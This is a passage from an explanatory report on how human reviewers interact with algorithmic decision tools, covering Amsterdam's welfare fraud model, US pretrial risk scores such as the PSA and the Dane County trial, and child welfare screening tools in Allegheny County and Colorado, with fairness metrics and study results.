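The city first ran what amounted to a silent trial on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The caseworkers wrongly sent more women than men for investigation, and seem to have been slightly easier on foreign applicants than on Dutch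 ones. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

### How fairness measures conflict

A different measure could have given a different answer about who was worse off. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
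| False positive share: share of the group that it wrongly flags | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the last because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

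A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, and 60 applications in group A and 40 in group B need investigating. In each group, the model finds half of these applications, and one in three of its flags is wrong. It therefore correctly flags 30 people in group A and 20 in group B, and wrongly flags 15 in group A and 10 in group B. The chance of a wrong flag for someone with a sound application is 37.5% in group A (15 out of 40) and 16.7% in group B (10 out of 60). Now suppose the city reduces the wrong flags in group A to 10 and changes nothing else. The false positive shares then match, at 10 wrong flags per 100 applicants, but 25% of the flags in group A are wrong, compared with 33% in group B.

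More generally, let p be the share of a group whose applications need investigating, t the share of those that the model finds, and d the false discovery rate. Then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × t

If p differs between two groups and the model makes some wrong flags, the formula shows that d, t and the false positive rate can't all be the same for both groups. Lighthouse Reports overstates this when it writes that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. A bad enough model can improve on several measures at once.

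In Amsterdam's figures, p is about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. But p depends on the judgments of the city's staff. If they were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants' papers, some of that difference is due to their bias, and no choice of fairness measure would remove it.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was reasonable, given how intrusive the investigations could be. But people with sound applications are still more likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to a group in which more applications need investigating. The 10 wrong flags in each group are spread among 40 people with sound applications in group A and 60 in group B.

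### Correcting one bias and creating another

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among the applications that had needed investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite for applications that had not needed investigating. This weakened the association in the training data between the circumstances of non-Western applicants and faulty applications. The retrained model's false positive shares for the two groups were almost equal, and it now looked substantially fairer than the caseworkers.

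The city did not try to correct other biases, and at least one got worse. The original model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting widened that gap.

In a made-up example, 400 applicants have nothing to investigate. Half are Dutch and half are not, and each half has equal numbers of parents and non-parents. The first model relies on recent changes of address, which are more common among the non-Dutch applicants. The corrected model instead relies on irregular income, which is equally common in both nationality groups but more common among parents.

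| Group | Wrongly flagged by the first model | Wrongly flagged by the corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch | 20% | 15% |
| Dutch | 10% | 15% |
| Parents | 15% | 22% |
| Non-parents | 15% | 8% |

Both models wrongly flag 60 people. The correction closes the gap between nationalities by moving some of the wrong flags from non-Dutch applicants to Dutch ones, but it opens a gap between parents and non-parents, which a check of nationality alone would miss.

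### The live pilot

For about three months in mid-2023, Smart Check screened every incoming welfare application, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Most of the reweighted model's biases were in the opposite direction from the original model's. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The model also failed at its main task. The number of investigations went up, and the share of flagged applications that needed investigating was almost the same as when caseworkers did the screening. Nobody could tell whether the model was now more or less biased than the caseworkers, because it had completely replaced their screening. The city could have compared the two directly if it had randomly left half of the applications with caseworkers.

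The extra investigations probably came from a threshold that was too low. A model trained on data in which more than half of the cases are suspicious will overestimate how many are suspicious in practice, and the city could have raised the threshold to compensate. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city may have overcorrected. If the original model would have been only slightly biased against foreign applicants in 2023, a correction large enough for the earlier data would have biased it against Dutch applicants. Three months of applications may also have been too few to measure such differences reliably.

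A second silent trial might have caught the problem. The Toronto hospital tested its retrained kidney model on another set of patients, but Amsterdam seems to have gone straight from good results on old applications to live use. As a result, people the model wrongly flagged risked an investigation while the city found out that the correction did not work on new applications.

In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

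### Why Amsterdam could stop

The tax authority had also evaluated its model, looking at whether it worked technically, how staff handled the cases, and what the checks yielded. In 2021 the Ministry of Finance admitted that the department had not thought enough about the model's purpose or its results as a whole. Under strict rules, a model that sends poor families with complicated childcare arrangements to reviewers will lead to many corrections, so it looks successful when judged by what the checks yield.

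Amsterdam had set aims that its model could fail to meet, and it counted wrong flags by group. As Lighthouse Reports describes them, the aims were directions for improvement rather than numerical limits, so officials still had to judge how bad a result counted as failure. But the pilot produced more investigations with no better hit rate, which was clearly a failure by the city's own standards. The city could also return the screening to caseworkers, and it had committed only to a short trial, without the successive phases of Utah's pilot for prescription renewals.

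The employees who reviewed Smart Check's flags contributed to this outcome because the city counted each flag they judged unfounded as an error. They did not correct the bias case by case, since no single file could reveal a gap of 22%. The tax authority's reviewers produced the same kind of information for years, but the department used it mainly to make the model better at predicting errors.

Stopping didn't make Amsterdam's process fair. It gave the screening back to caseworkers, who had wrongly singled out women before the pilot.

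### Was it worth building?

Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, write that the city followed emerging best practice and put a vast amount of time and money into the project. An obvious objection is that the city should have spent that time and money on something other than an algorithm, such as more caseworkers or help with filling in forms.

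The tax authority's experience offers some support for this. When citizenship stopped predicting errors in childcare applications, the department said that better public information and an improved application form had reduced mistakes. If that is right, helping applicants removed a difference that the department had used for five years to select people for checks. The department later tested a much simpler approach. In September 2021 it decided on a pilot with 500 rent benefit applications, using fixed warning signs such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. Under this approach, officials know why they have received a file and tell the applicant the reason.

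The reply is that without an algorithm, caseworkers would still have done the screening, and it was the Smart Check project that compared their errors across groups. A working model would also have spared many people a needless investigation, and the city could not have known beforehand that this one would not work.

This is a good reason to run a trial, but a weaker reason to build the model. The city could have measured the caseworkers' bias without machine learning, by having experts re-examine a sample of their files. It could then have tried clearer forms and better training before deciding whether enough of the problem remained to justify a model.

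## Pretrial risk scores: how judges use and override them

Dane County, Wisconsin, gave court officials a risk score for people awaiting trial. For two and a half years, the officials saw the score in a random half of cases, which provided the comparison with unaided human decisions that Amsterdam's live pilot lacked. Showing the score had no measurable effect on crime, missed court dates, time in jail or racial differences. Researchers have found that judges in other American courts often override such scores, and that most judges in one city overrode them badly. Some of these apparent mistakes may reflect aims that the scores leave out.

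### The decision and the score

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge or another court official holds a short hearing to decide whether the person can go home until the case ends. The official can release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as monitoring, or require bail, which is money the person deposits with the court. People who can't pay stay in jail without having been convicted. State laws differ on what officials should consider, but *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) notes that the risks that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime are prominent almost everywhere.

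A pretrial risk score estimates these risks from what happened in past cases. One widely used tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. More than 40 jurisdictions have adopted it, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. The PSA uses nine factors, most of them about the person's criminal record. Age is the only demographic factor, so race and sex are not inputs. The tool produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime.

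The scores can be worked out by hand. For the risk of missing court, a person gets one point if another charge was pending at the time of the alleged offence, one for any earlier conviction, and one for a missed court date more than two years ago. A single missed date in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. Someone with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one recent missed date therefore has four of a possible seven points, which converts to a score of 4 out of 6.

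A separate formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines the scores with other information, including local policy, to produce a recommendation. In Dane County the recommendation is either cash bail or a "signature bond", release on a signed promise to return. The formula reflects how much risk the county will tolerate, so an official who overrides the recommendation may agree with the prediction but disagree with the policy.

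### The missing outcomes of people in jail

Researchers can observe whether a defendant comes to court only if the judge releases that person. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Researchers can't assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar records, because the judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat described in a police statement.

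One solution uses differences in strictness between judges to avoid guessing what jailed people would have done. Imagine a court that randomly assigns 100 cases to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. To test an algorithm, researchers take the lenient judge's 90 released people, whose outcomes are all known, and have the algorithm choose ten of them to jail. If six of those ten missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80, so the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

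This method can't test an algorithm that would release people whom even the most lenient judge jails. For them, researchers still need an assumption.

### The case for following the score

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to bail decisions in New York City. They trained a machine-learning model more elaborate than the PSA and simulated the results of letting it decide. The model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

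"Crime" here chiefly means missing court. According to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study by the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, the researchers predicted missed court dates because these were the only legal basis for the release decision in the city's non-felony cases. They did not simulate decisions about whether to set bail or how much to set.

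The headline figures also depend on estimates of what jailed people would have done if released, based on released people with similar records. The comparison of strict and lenient judges supports the claim that the model ranks people better than judges do, but it doesn't establish the full size of the gain. The simulation assumes that preventing misconduct is all that judges should care about, and that courts would follow the model in every case.

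A later study of New York City by the economist Ashesh Rambachan was more cautious. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, Courthouse News reported, but most judges may make no such mistakes.

### Kentucky: the effect of a recommendation

Kentucky judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. That month they also began to receive recommendations to be lenient, but only in cases that scored below a cut-off. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, updated 2025) uses this change as a natural experiment. Judges had the same prediction as before, so any extra change in cases just below the cut-off, compared with those just above it, was probably due to the recommendation. Lenient bail decisions rose by 30–40% in these marginal cases.

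Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can say that release was the official recommendation. A judge may therefore follow the recommendation without trusting it at all, even though this looks like automation bias. Training judges to be more sceptical of algorithms would do little to change this motive.

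The Intercept (2020) reported that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, even though the tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. Both findings can be true because some people released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. The brief also found enormous variation in how closely judges followed the recommendations.

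In a 2019 paper, Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also reports that the Kentucky tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. The recommendation made judges more lenient overall, but white defendants benefited more.

### Virginia: when judges have another aim

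Evidence from Virginia applies only indirectly to bail, because the state's risk score was for sentencing people convicted of felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but that this did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. The 2019 version of the paper reported that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

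Many of the overrides involved young people. They tended to have high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges often gave them lighter sentences than the scores implied. A judge who thinks that young people are less to blame for what they do has a reason to disregard part of the score, even if this looks like a mistake to someone who only wants to predict crime.

This complicates the case that Kleinberg and colleagues make, because researchers may count a judge's deliberate choice as a prediction error. What counts as bias also depends on the purpose of the decision. Leniency towards the young is a bias if sentences exist only to prevent crime, but if sentences should also reflect blame, the greater problem is a score that counts youth against a person.

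That defence does not apply to racial differences. Stevenson reported racial disparities both in the Virginia score and in how judges applied it, according to a lecture summary from Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021).

### Which judges override well

Averages across a court can hide large differences between its judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a US city, using data that start in October 2016. They compared misconduct among the people each judge released with the misconduct expected if the judge had followed the algorithm to release the same number of people. Keeping the number the same separates a judge's skill in choosing whom to release from the judge's leniency.

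When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events.

A court therefore has a reason to let some judges override more freely than others. But judges can't easily tell which group they belong to, since they never see how the people they jailed would have behaved if released. The researchers needed many cases, and judges with comparable caseloads, to tell the two groups apart.

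More public scrutiny doesn't seem to solve this. A companion paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Elections are a kind of institutional check, but voters mostly hear about defendants who commit crimes after a judge releases them, and rarely about those kept in jail for no good reason.

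### The Dane County trial: design

In Dane County, officials called commissioners run the first hearings. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived. In even-numbered cases, staff gave the commissioner a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age information behind them, and the prosecution and defence also had access to the PSA. The commissioner got no printout in odd-numbered cases. In every case, the commissioner had a sworn police account of the arrest, and often heard from the defence about the person's job, family and time in the area.

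Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing that shows how the recommendation could matter. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail from a man accused of assault who had also missed a court date, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The commissioner called it a close call and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond.

The most detailed results cover 1,891 people's first arrests in the first year of the trial, about 40% of its cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the commissioner's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, which staff calculated for every case:

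| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA favoured cash bail, commissioner chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA favoured a signature bond, commissioner chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All signature bonds | 74.8% | 74.4% |

Seeing the PSA raised commissioners' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but left the overall share of signature bonds almost unchanged. Commissioners who saw it overrode 48% of its cash bail recommendations and 11% of its signature bond recommendations, so most overrides were lenient. But commissioners also disagreed with the PSA in 30% of cases where it was hidden, so most of the disagreement came from ordinary judgment rather than a reaction to the score.

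### The Dane County trial: accuracy

The researchers considered two kinds of error. A commissioner could give a signature bond to someone who was then arrested for a new crime, or require cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime if given a signature bond. Nobody can count the second kind directly, but the random design lets the researchers measure how much its frequency changed.

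| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Because the two groups were random, each should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. That share is unknown, but with the PSA, 0.7 percentage points more of the group were people who received a signature bond and stayed out of trouble. Unnecessary cash bail must therefore have fallen by 0.7 points. In symbols, if FP is the share of unnecessary cash bail and TN the share of signature bonds followed by no new crime, then FP + TN is the same in both groups, so:

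change in FP = −(change in TN)

Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell by 1.1 points, which brings the drop in all errors to about 1.7 points. But with around 950 cases in each group, this simple calculation has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of the cases and found no statistically significant change overall or for any racial group or sex. The interim data rule out a large improvement, but a modest one is still possible.

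They also estimated how the PSA would have done alone. It didn't decide any case in the trial by itself, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even in the best case, the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner's decisions did. The data clearly favoured the commissioner if unnecessary bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime, and didn't clearly favour the PSA at any weighting they tried. Llama3, a 2024 language model given the same few facts, was also harsher than the commissioner, though this is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

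This seems to contradict the finding that 90% of judges in another city did worse than an algorithm, probably partly because the two studies made different comparisons. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of the Dane County cases, whereas the commissioner required it in 25%. A tool that recommends bail more often will also recommend it unnecessarily more often, even if it ranks people equally well. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the release rate constant. The Dane County result is good evidence against following the PSA's recommendations as the county had set them, but weaker evidence that the commissioner was better at telling who was risky.

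### The Dane County trial: race and sex

If decisions had followed the PSA alone, non-white arrestees would have faced significantly more unnecessary cash bail than they did under the commissioner. In a longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that the PSA's overall error rate for this group was also significantly higher than the commissioner's, for both new crimes and new violent crimes. For white arrestees, the comparison was mostly inconclusive. These results don't prove that the PSA treated the two groups differently, because an effect of the same size could have gone undetected among white arrestees.

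Imai and colleagues sorted people into three categories: those who would cause no trouble whatever the decision, those whom bail would stop from causing trouble, and those whom it wouldn't. They define decisions as fair if people in the same category have the same chance of cash bail, regardless of race or sex. They found that showing the PSA to the commissioner had no statistically significant effect on the difference in that chance between white and non-white men in the same category. The data included too few women to compare them by race in the same way.

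The PSA appeared to widen an existing gap between men and women. Commissioners already required cash bail more often from men than from women at the same risk level. With the PSA, they seemed to become more lenient towards women, whether risky or not, and somewhat stricter with risky men. These estimates assume that the researchers' data capture everything relevant that the commissioner knew. The researchers tested how sensitive the results were to that assumption, and the estimates for women were the least certain.

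All these measures also rely on the recorded outcome. A "new crime" in the data usually means a new arrest, so if police watch one group more closely, its members will look riskier than they are. A randomized trial of the score doesn't correct this bias.

### The final results, and why so little changed

In January 2024, Griffin, Danser and colleagues reported on the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Commissioners had moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for the risk of a new crime, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA and 58% when the commissioner didn't. But 28% of people whose commissioner saw the PSA committed a new crime, compared with 27% of the others, a difference well within chance. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness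 also didn't change significantly.

The researchers suggest two reasons. People with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones, so the PSA did not distinguish risks well in Dane County. Bail also seemed to make little difference, since they estimated that the decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of people. If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented very little misconduct, although it could still have spared people unnecessary bail.

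The measured effect may also have been smaller because the same commissioners handled cases with and without the printout. They could have learned how the tool worked and applied its logic when they didn't have it, but Imai and colleagues looked for signs that earlier cases influenced later ones and found none.

Dane County had a better pilot than Amsterdam's, but it extended the PSA before it knew the result. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible people in custody from 3 January 2020. The interim report was due two months after that date, according to a schedule from the Access to Justice Lab (2018), the Harvard group that ran the trial with the county. A year after the final report, the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still described the PSA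 as something commissioners may use but need not follow. Since the trial found no harm, continuing was not reckless, but the results didn't give the county a reason to continue.

Results were better in one respect in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where MDRC found that the county released more defendants after adopting the PSA, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time, and the finding may mainly show that it had been jailing people unnecessarily. The Access to Justice Lab also planned randomized trials in several Utah counties, and in 2024 it said it would give Dane County combined results from other places. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

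### What overrides did to bias

Overrides had different effects in different courts. In Kentucky, they increased racial disparity because judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. In Virginia, judges shifted the burden away from young people by punishing them less than their scores implied, while racial disparities remained. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the best tenth of judges made fairer decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it.

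In Dane County, the commissioners' freedom to disagree with the PSA probably protected some non-white arrestees from unnecessary bail. But commissioners who never saw the PSA gave them about the same protection. These results support leaving the decision to a person, at least when the tool is as harsh as this one, but they don't show that reviewing the tool's output made the commissioners' judgments fairer.

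Courts could learn more from overrides than they usually do. A court that recorded each override and the reason for it could check whether judges reject lenient recommendations more often for one racial group, even without knowing what jailed people would have done if released. The records alone wouldn't show whether every difference was unjustified, but a gap like Kentucky's would be a reason to investigate.

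## Child welfare screening: caseworkers and the algorithm's errors

The scores in the bail studies worked as designed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave child welfare staff wrong scores in some cases for about a year and a half. Staff often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the staff could also look up much of the information the algorithm used.

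### The hotline and the tool

When someone reports a concern about a child, the county's staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the home. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges what the law defines as abuse. Staff have discretion over most other reports, which mainly concern neglect, and they screen in a little under half of these. A wrong decision can traumatize a family with an unnecessary investigation or leave a child in danger.

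The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. A caseworker gathers details about the report, searches the county's records on everyone involved and makes a recommendation. The caseworker runs the tool only after these steps, then passes the file and the score to a supervisor, who makes the final decision.

The first version used records of earlier child welfare reports, along with records from criminal justice, mental health and addiction services, and public benefits. Race was not an input. One model estimated the chance that someone would report a child again within two years if staff screened the report out. Another estimated the chance that the child would be in foster care within two years if staff screened the report in. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score.

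A foster care score of 18 or more produced the label "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could override it by documenting a reason. Supervisors did so for 21% of the children concerned, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). An earlier study, which used the labels staff actually saw, found a rate of 34%.

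### A fault that served as an experiment

That earlier study was De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The tool's database queries sometimes wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. When the researchers later recalculated the scores, they found that most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

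Normally, when a caseworker agrees with a score, researchers can't tell whether the caseworker followed it or reached the same conclusion from the same facts. The fault let researchers distinguish these explanations because families with the same displayed score could have different correct scores. If staff simply followed the displayed score, they would investigate these families equally often, regardless of the correct scores. Researchers could not ethically have set up this test by giving staff wrong scores on purpose.

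The study covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. Staff took the tool into account. Among cases whose correct score put them in the mandatory category, the share they screened in rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%.

Staff did not simply follow the algorithm's scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score staff saw, even when the foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

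The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. When staff screened in a case whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, the agency went on to provide services more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for other investigated cases in that range.

Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. When the tool displayed the mandatory label by mistake, they still screened in 57% of cases, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and something under 34% of the correct ones, which is a fairly modest ability to tell them apart. (Overriding a correct label isn't always an error, because the score comes from past records and not from what the caller has just said.)

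The fault was also not random, because a family whose score was too low had, by definition, more warning signs in its records than the score reflected. The results show that staff used those signs, but not that they realised the score was wrong. Their overrides protected individual children but apparently did not alert anyone to the fault. Routinely comparing displayed scores with recalculated ones could have revealed it much sooner.

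### Racial differences with and without the staff

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone, screening in every child with a score of 15 or more. They originally found a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children it would have screened in, compared with 9 points under the staff's actual decisions. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, published revised figures:

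| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The large reduction is relative to a policy that the county never used. The gap has hardly changed since before the tool was introduced. The staff seem to have kept the tool from widening it.

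The hypothetical policy would also have screened in more children than the staff did, 58% compared with about 47%, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. If the tool had screened in only the children in the mandatory category, it would have selected 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, still a gap of 11.7 points.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the staff corrected a bias. Suppose they screen in a share a of the children the tool would select and a share b of the others, regardless of race. Then:

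gap after review = (a − b) × gap under the tool alone

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 4. If staff tossed a coin in every case, a would equal b and the gap would disappear. Frequent disagreement with the tool therefore narrows the gap even if staff have no good reason to disagree. In the original data, staff screened in a slightly higher share of high-scoring Black children (about 69%) than of high-scoring white children (about 65%).

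### What the staff said they were doing

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Most said they weighed the whole report and treated the score as one piece of information. One caseworker wanted to screen out a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. Another wanted to investigate a mother accused of withholding her daughter's mental health medicine, although the tool had labelled the case low-risk.

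Many caseworkers thought that the tool overestimated the risk in families who had a lot of contact with public services. They reasoned that the county's records include a poor family's visits to a public clinic but not a richer family's visits to a private therapist. The county replied that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families.

Four caseworkers and three supervisors said they didn't base decisions on race, but five caseworkers said they took account of racial bias in who gets reported. The interviews took place about three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers had shown staff the figures on racial gaps. The explanations are plausible but may partly be hindsight.

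### Why equal screening rates may not be fair

One objection is that the two groups may not face the same danger. Suppose an agency receives 100 reports about each group, with 30 children in danger in the first and 20 in the second. If it investigates 25 reports from each, its screening rates are equal, but even if it chooses perfectly, it misses five endangered children in the first group and investigates five families unnecessarily in the second. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their data can't separate warranted from unwarranted differences in screening rates.

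Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither the tool alone nor the staff was clearly more accurate. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the agency removed the child within two years or someone made another report within two months. On the original data, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time and the staff 46.5%. On the corrected data, the tool was right 48.4% of the time and the staff 50.4%.

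The outcomes are also poor measures of danger. An investigation makes removal more likely, and a second report may come from a vengeful former partner. Staff told the researchers they were looking for immediate threats, such as a home with no food, not trying to predict foster care.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, try to isolate the unwarranted part of the racial disparity in screening. Two of the three built the tool and have an interest in a data analytics company, which is a reason for some caution about their results. They compared Black and white children with the same estimated chance of entering foster care within six months if left at home. Before the tool was introduced, staff were roughly 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to screen in the Black children. Afterwards, the difference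 was 6 to 7 points.

They also found fewer missed cases. The share of reports that staff screened out but that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the county could have contributed. The overall narrowing of the screening gap partly reversed in later years.

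The biggest and most lasting improvement was among the highest-risk reports, where the tool makes investigation the default and the racial gap in screening fell by 6 points, or about 65%. Cheng and colleagues credit the staff's freedom to disagree with the tool, whereas this result suggests that a rule making disagreement harder helped. Both could be right, because Cheng and colleagues compare the staff with the tool alone, while the other study compares them with staff who had no tool.

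### A randomized trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence that such a tool can help children comes from a trial that Grimon and Mills ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children (*Better Together?*, 2025). Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and agree on which to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of foster care within two years. Families kept their assignment if someone reported them again, so teams never saw scores for the comparison group, except for a few children whose households changed.

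Use of the tool was voluntary, and no score triggered a default. The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The p-value was 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not how to combine them. All six fell, so the evidence is encouraging, though not conclusive.

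The teams seem to have become better at choosing which families to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, although the teams didn't investigate more families or shift their investigations towards children with high scores. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history, which freed the team to think about what was new. Most of the benefit came in harder cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

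The evidence on differences between groups is much weaker. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income appeared to shrink by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant change because of a software error.

Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. With it, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. Such a large change would be important if it held up elsewhere, but the sample included only 170 Black children, and some subgroups contained only a couple of dozen children.

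The trial compared people who had an algorithm with people who didn't. Letting the algorithm decide alone would have been illegal and impractical, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed and concluded that the teams would probably have done better than the algorithm alone. The trial therefore directly supports giving people a score to inform their judgment, but it offers only indirect evidence that human review improves on the algorithm's decisions.

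### Why review may have worked here

Allegheny's staff probably needed information from outside the tool to catch its errors. They had the caller's account and the underlying records, so they could see a family's earlier reports even when the tool counted none. A Robodebt officer with only an annual income total had no comparable information.

Comparing the tool's scores with the agency's records protects against some errors better than others. If the agency's past removals were biased, the records and the scores would share that bias, and a caseworker might see nothing wrong.

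Outside information is also not enough. Judges hear things that a risk score leaves out, but most judges in one city still overrode the score badly. The child welfare staff had other advantages. In Allegheny, a caseworker and a supervisor both considered each report, and staff often asked colleagues about hard cases. In Colorado, the whole team had to agree, and about a quarter of the discussions lasted at least 15 minutes. The tool improved equity more in larger teams there, although the county didn't assign people to teams at random.

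De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny's staff had learned to make these decisions before they had a score, and that newer staff might not cope as well with a faulty one. If so, a successful early trial could make human review look more effective than it will be ten years later. They also note that the tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of inputs might have revealed the false zeros, or it might have led staff to think they didn't need to check the records.

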